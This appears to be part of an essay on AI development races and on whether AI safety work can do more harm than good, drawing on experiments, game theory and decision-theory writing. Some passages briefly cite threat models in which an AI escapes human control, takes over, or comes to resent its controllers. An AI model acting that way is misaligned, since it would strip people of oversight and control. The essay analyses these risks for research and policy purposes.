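In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2.

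The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of choices that were unsafe, from round 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.84). People's willingness to gamble in a separate task also didn't predict how they would play. The 10% version, which the researchers added later, produced more unsafe play than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

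The rules may help explain why a 90% risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safely, one unsafe move is enough to win and carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes that move would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing safely throughout and sharing the prize.

The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would play unsafely were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This estimate is for a player who had previously played safely, with the race close to its average position. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the link may not be causal. But if people do copy each other, a careful competitor might encourage its rivals to be careful too.

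The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. When both players had just played safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). When the player had just played unsafely and the opponent safely, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to play unsafely.

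The experiment also provides little evidence on whether a careful developer should join, because every player had exactly one rival. Measuring the effect of a new competitor would require a comparison with people playing alone or against several rivals. The stakes were a few pounds, and unsafe players could hurt only themselves. AI companies can lose billions by falling behind, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so they may have even more reason to take risks. But regulators, concern for their reputations and objections from staff could hold them back.

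### Are reckless developers less competent?

The race would be less worrying if ignoring safety made developers bad at building AI. Careless developers would then fall behind on their own, and a careful one would have a good chance of winning even if it started with less money.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page from the online companion to their book. They point out that cutting corners often helps a company compete, and cite Volkswagen and Boeing, which were and still are giants in competitive industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing managers knew about flaws in a 737 MAX flight control system and played them down before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

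These examples show that a reckless company can succeed, but not how often it does. Volkswagen and Boeing are famous partly because they were large enough to survive their scandals, and looking only at survivors leaves out the careless companies that went bankrupt. The two companies had also spent decades learning to build good cars and aeroplanes before they cut these corners. Still, the argument for waiting until the reckless developer fails depends on recklessness being a serious handicap before a disaster happens, and neither case suggests that it is.

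AI companies offer some evidence on the other side. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, the best safety grades went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also build some of the most capable models. Money may explain much of this, since a rich company can afford both safety work and capable models. Still, the joining calculation assumes a careful developer that is less capable, and that doesn't describe these leading companies well.

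Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that any company could use today's methods to build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, the careful developer's system in the joining calculation is almost as dangerous as the indifferent developer's. If the chance of catastrophe is 95% with the careful developer's system and 99% with the other, even a 40% chance that the careful developer wins lowers the risk by only 1.6 percentage points, and a small increase in competition would cancel that.

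### How one careful developer behaved

Anthropic is the best-known company to have entered the race while presenting itself as more careful than its rivals. It promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026.

The usual argument against making such a pledge alone is that a rival will press ahead, so a careful company that pauses would give the lead to a worse one. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among those who have argued that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building very powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

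The joining calculation gives this argument some support. If a careful developer leaves the race and nobody else slows down, the risk rises from 42% to 50%. But the 30% risk from the careful developer's own system assumes that the developer will stay careful when doing so requires sacrifices. If its willingness to pause was part of what made it safer, dropping the pledge might raise that figure to 40%. Joining the race would then lower the risk by only 4 points, before counting the risk added by extra competition.

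Gan's results also make a lone pause look less futile than the argument implies. When one of three labs cuts its capabilities research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The overall risk falls from 75% to 57%, an 18-point drop that is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. Rivals could speed up instead if the prize were smaller, and the restrained lab gives up most of its chance of winning. A pause can therefore benefit the world even if it hurts the lab that pauses, as long as the other labs are no more dangerous than that lab.

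Before Anthropic dropped the pledge, Yudkowsky and Soares had complained that it changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them, and that its plans were vague. They also criticised Amodei for comparing AI to cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress, when he put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10% to 25%. They thought a company that felt forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race.

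In September 2026 Amodei did call for slower development of AI capabilities. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he wanted to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace development.

A company that drops a promise to pause alone and then asks everyone to slow down together is not necessarily being inconsistent. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that cares only about profit should do both, because it gains from a joint slowdown and loses from a lone one. The call for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that a company is unusually careful. Some critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits.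 A rule that kept developers in their current order would benefit the leader.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up internal controls, outside audits and board committees. The accord didn't limit their speed, and in November Gan concluded that it wouldn't slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. He expects the audits to lower the risk only if they lead to more or better safety work. When he raised the share of computing power that every lab used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs raced faster, but the risk still fell from 75% to 54%.

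### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the winner's. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) They write mostly about countries, but much of the argument also applies to companies.

They begin with the view they oppose. Two sides each decide whether to race, with the following payoffs:

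| | The other side doesn't race | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You don't race | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for them |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for them | 2 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that these payoffs leave out most of the danger. They list several ways advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. An AI might escape human control, or whoever controls it might use it to dominate everyone else. A country might start a war to avoid losing the race. Rapid change could weaken society until it collapsed, or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems they could no longer do without. Most of these dangers also threaten whoever wins the race.

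Suppose the danger from each side that races lowers both sides' payoffs by an extra c units. Before subtracting c, racing gains you 1 unit if the other side holds back and 2 units if it races. When c is below 1, racing is better for you whatever the other side does. When c is between 1 and 2, you do best by matching the other side's choice. When c is above 2, holding back is better even if the other side races.

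These ranges resemble the ones Fudenberg and Koh found, and they show where people disagree about the careful developer. Those who want it to join think that the indifferent developer will race anyway and that a second competitor adds little danger, while those who don't think it adds a lot. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible because a developer's decision can influence its rival's.

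They also question whether building AGI first would let a country dominate the others. If it wouldn't, losing the race would be less terrible. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence, because it could bring most of the benefits with much less risk.

People who favour racing argue that progress in alignment may depend on studying powerful systems and using them as research assistants. If so, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, and a safety group without a leading model would be working on the wrong systems. But the group may not have to build a leading model itself. If an existing company gives it access to one, it can do the research without adding another competitor.

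Unlike countries, companies have no armies to deter each other, and an agreement among competitors to slow down may break competition law, a problem Gan raises about any common rule. The White House accord avoids part of this problem because it covers safety controls but not speed, and for the same reason Gan doesn't expect it to slow anyone down.

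## How should someone choose when the effect could be good or bad?

Someone who knows all the ways safety work can backfire still has to decide whether to do any. People who have spent years in the field disagree about how often it backfires.

Some alignment researchers think serious safety work is far more likely to be useless than harmful. Changing the world usually takes a lot of effort, so they doubt that a project will do enormous damage by accident. They think harm is more likely when people try to gain power or undermine somebody else's plans. One reply is that AI research began with well-meaning people who wanted machines to do useful tasks, yet it may turn out to be very dangerous.

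In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) puts the chance that AI safety has been good for the world so far at "maybe 60%". He says he has no properly considered view, and he is judging the whole field, which includes much stronger work than that of six people with a small budget. He worries, among other things, that a human dictator with obedient AI might be worse than an AI that took over by itself, and that AI systems might come to dislike the people trying to control them.

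Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, was more doubtful in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He put one person's odds of doing good below 51 to 49, at "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested 60 to 40, though he thought most of the work would make no difference. Wiblin was thinking of the next 20 to 50 years and Karnofsky of the next several billion. Karnofsky accepted that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for someone with a narrower aim, so their views were closer than their estimates.

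These figures aren't enough to decide whether the work is worth doing, because the size of the effects matters too. If a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm, the average harm has to be 1.5 times as large as the average benefit to cancel it out (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5).

| Chance that the work helps, if it has any effect | Average harm that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
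| 90% | 9 times the average benefit |
| 60% | 1.5 times |
| 51% | 1.04 times |
| 50.1% | 1.004 times |

A high chance of having no effect doesn't change these ratios. If a project has a 95% chance of doing nothing, a 3% chance of helping and a 2% chance of doing harm, the harm still has to be 1.5 times as large as the benefit to cancel it out in expectation. Compared with a project that is certain to have an effect, the expected benefit and the expected harm are both smaller by the same proportion.

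Karnofsky agreed that doubling all safety work would have better than 51-to-49 odds of doing good, because some of the mistakes would average out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that the projects together do more good than harm is about 58% with 101 independent projects and about 98% with 10,001. But if all the projects make the same mistake, such as making dangerous systems look safe, adding more projects doesn't improve the odds.

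### Deciding on a shaky estimate

Schmied says his 60% has "very low credal resilience", meaning that new evidence could easily change it. An unstable estimate can still be the best one available, so acting on it isn't necessarily reckless.

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) compares a coin toss with the time of day in a place you have never heard of. You might put the chance of heads and the chance that it is before noon there both at 50%. More research won't change your estimate for the coin much, but a few seconds on the internet will move your estimate for the time close to 0 or 100%. If you had to bet before looking anything up, you should treat the two bets alike.

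If you have time to look things up, an unstable estimate is a reason to do so. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units. The group could instead ask for a review and go ahead only if the verdict is favourable:

| How often the review is right, whether the project is good or bad | Expected value of following its verdict |
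|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 units |
| 80% | 0.4 units |
| 100% | 0.6 units |

A review that is right 80% of the time doubles the expected value, so it is worth doing if the effort it takes is worth less than 0.2 units. One that is right only 60% of the time doesn't raise the expected value at all.

Lewis also warns against rounding a rough estimate to make it look more modest. Someone who rounded 60% to "about even" would value this project at zero. He recommends giving the exact figure and saying how much it might change, for example "60%, but another week's work would probably change it by 15 points".

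### When no estimate seems justified

Lewis assumes that people always have a best estimate to use. Some philosophers doubt this, because an action's consequences spread too far for anyone to follow.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers the effects of helping an old woman across the road. The delay changes when other people reach places and whom they meet, and eventually which children some of them conceive. What those children do may matter far more than the woman's safe crossing. We can't expect these effects to cancel out. If there are 10,000 of them, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, their total will on average be about 80 units from zero.

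Greaves argues that we can still decide whether to help. We have no more reason to expect better unforeseeable effects from helping than from walking past, so these effects add nothing to the expected value of either. If a safe crossing is worth one unit, helping has an expected value of one unit, even though with those 10,000 effects it makes the world better only about 50.4% of the time. Work with odds as close to even as Karnofsky's can therefore be well worth doing.

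But Greaves thinks we face a real problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety seems to fit. A method for controlling AI might prevent an AI takeover but might also help a dictator, and we have no reason to assume that these possibilities balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

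If no single probability seems justified, someone can use a range. Suppose the chance that a project helps could reasonably be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and that it would do one unit of good if it helps and one unit of harm if it doesn't. Its expected value is between −0.3 and +0.3 units. Someone who doesn't pick a single probability from the range can't say whether the project is better than doing nothing.

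DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we can't compare strategies by expected value, because we can't even imagine many of the futures that matter. In a discussion of Schmied's list, he added that the effects we can think of are a tiny and biased sample of all effects. Even if most of them look good, he said, we can infer little about the rest. Schmied was more willing to extrapolate from the known effects, but said it would take time to explain why.

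According to Brinkman, in *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 because of similar doubts.

Cluelessness isn't an argument for doing nothing, though, because we can't say that inaction is better if we can't compare it with safety work. Karnofsky points out that even handing out malaria nets would have close to 50/50 odds of doing good or harm if we counted its effects on all future generations. Most people would hand out the nets anyway, because they care about the children who would otherwise die. Someone could likewise do safety work to protect people alive today, while admitting they have no idea how it will affect the world in a million years.

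### When one group can decide for everybody

Even if every group makes a reasonable estimate, a field with many groups can take too many risks. Suppose any of five groups could carry out a harmful project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens even when nobody is selfish or biased. If N groups each have a probability p of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In effect, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few could do little harm. Their descendants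 destroyed large areas of farmland.

Poor judgement makes the unilateralist's curse worse, which is a particular concern with weak groups. Suppose a project's true value is −1 unit and each group's estimate has a normally distributed error. With a standard deviation of 1 unit, each group has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of five groups goes ahead. With a standard deviation of 2 units, these figures rise to 31% and 84%.

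The unilateralist's curse affects safety work that one group can do without anyone's agreement and that has consequences for everybody else. For example, it applies to publishing a safety method that also makes AI more powerful, because publication can't be undone. Private research is much less of a concern, and so is a method that has no effect until a company adopts it. But if several companies can each decide whether to adopt a method, a flawed one could be used even if only one of them trusts it.

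One group can also wrongly prevent something good. If a pause in AI development needs every leading company to take part, a single company that underestimates the danger can block it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups share their evidence and reasoning, and hold a vote if they still disagree. In the five-group example, a majority would approve the harmful project only if at least three groups made the mistake, which has about a 6% chance. The vote would also block a few good projects. If each group had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, the majority would still approve it about 94% of the time.

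Groups that can't hold a vote can try to imagine how one would go. They can also ask what it would mean if they were the only ones in favour, since other groups may already have had the same idea and decided against it. In one version of the mathematical model, the errors in people's estimates are as large as the typical differences between projects. If four people are able to act, each should then go ahead only if the project looks to them at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing.

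*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them. Many people have done good by defying the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successes more easily than failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. An employee who wants to reveal a danger at an AI company is in a similar position, and shouldn't let a vote among colleagues who own shares in the company decide.

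### What weak work displaces

A weak project can also take people and money away from better work. Whether this makes the world worse depends on what those people would otherwise have done.

Suppose each person on a weak project produces one unit of useful safety work a year and each person on a strong project produces ten. A weak project hires six people for a year. Five would otherwise have done no safety work, and the sixth would have joined a strong project. The weak project produces six units and the strong one loses ten, a net loss of four. But if one of the other five learns enough to join a strong project the following year, that person makes up the loss in about five months.

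The training argument is therefore strongest for people who have no better way into the field. It is a poor reason to recruit someone a strong team already wants to hire.

A project can draw people away from better work even if it hires none of them. Karnofsky imagines alignment research that gets people so excited that they abandon another approach. If the new approach then fails and the abandoned one would have worked, the research has done tremendous harm.

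Researchers may also prefer easy problems to important ones. A researcher who makes an AI refuse a particular kind of request can publish the result within months, while one who works on how to trust an AI far more intelligent than any human may have nothing to show for years. Funders and employers see the first researcher's results and newcomers copy that work, so the field can grow quickly without getting closer to solving the harder problem.

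Brinkman describes how hard it is to notice when a safety project makes no difference or makes things worse, because it can still have users, citations and funding. A company whose product fails will usually lose customers, but a safety group can fail for years while everyone around it thinks it is doing well.

Someone who works on easier problems can reply that nobody can work directly on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Karnofsky thinks researchers have much more useful work to do than they did five years earlier, because they can now study systems that show early versions of the dangers but aren't yet powerful enough to take over. If AI of roughly human ability can help with alignment research, as he hopes, then making such a system reliable enough to use also contributes to the harder problem. But this defence only covers easy problems whose solutions help with harder ones, so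 a researcher who relies on it should be able to say what the next step would be.

Some critics think that most technical alignment work is useless, as most work in any field is, and that the people doing it would do more good by explaining the danger or helping companies and governments slow down together. They could be right, because the chance of a dangerous deployment matters as much as the chance of failure. But attempts to influence policy can backfire too. Schmied mentions political polarisation and conflict between great powers as possible harms. Wiblin notes that fewer AI projects under tighter control may reduce the danger from misaligned AI but make it easier for a small group to seize power. Karnofsky doubts that giving a government more options is a safe compromise, because the government may use them badly.

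The best alternative may have nothing to do with AI. Jamie Harris, commenting on Schmied's list, suggested that AI safety may have drawn people and money away from more valuable work. Schmied doubted that this was a major factor because AI seems so important. Karnofsky also thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but he wouldn't tell someone to give up an incredible opportunity to help farm animals or the world's poorest people for mediocre AI work.

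### Making mistakes less costly

People who can't tell whether their work will help can still do it in ways that limit the damage if it does harm.

One way to choose is to favor steps that can be undone. A group with a new safety method can show it to a few trusted people before publishing it. If one of them spots a dangerous use, the group can still keep the details private. Some researchers hold back ideas that might speed up AI until somebody else publishes them, and then discuss them freely. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, they agreed on guidelines for continuing. The pause delayed their work, but they could restart the experiments at any time.

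A reversible decision can still do harm. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the damage may happen before anyone notices it, and that repairing it takes resources.

Outside review helps most when the reviewers are likely to notice something the group has missed. Brinkman says AI safety experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help. But reviewers who share the group's assumptions may be no better at judging the project than the group itself. After two published studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, some scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. A safety group could similarly ask a security expert how a criminal would use its results, and ask a capabilities researcher whether those results would help build a stronger model.

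Researchers can also reduce false confidence by saying what their results don't show. Suppose an AI passes all 500 of a group's safety tests. If it failed 0.6% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, it would fail about 6,000 times in a million uses. This estimate also assumes that ordinary use resembles the tests. Reporting that the AI passed 500 tests could therefore reassure a company far more than it should, unless the group also reports how high the failure rate could still be and which situations it didn't test.

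Finally, a group can decide in advance what would make it stop. Suppose a five-year project has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good every year and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm every year. Its expected value is 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1 unit. If the group can tell after one year whether the project is harmful, and stops if it is, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 units.

This works only if the harm becomes visible and ends when the project does. A published method may go on doing harm after its inventors have stopped work, so they should decide before publishing what would make them hold it back. A group is also less likely to miss a failure if it chooses a test that it can't easily explain away, such as whether any developer has adopted its method within two years. Somebody who joins an AI company to make it more careful could write down what they hope to change and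 ask a friend outside the company to check after a year whether it has changed. By then, a good salary and colleagues they like may make it much harder for the employee to judge fairly whether to leave.
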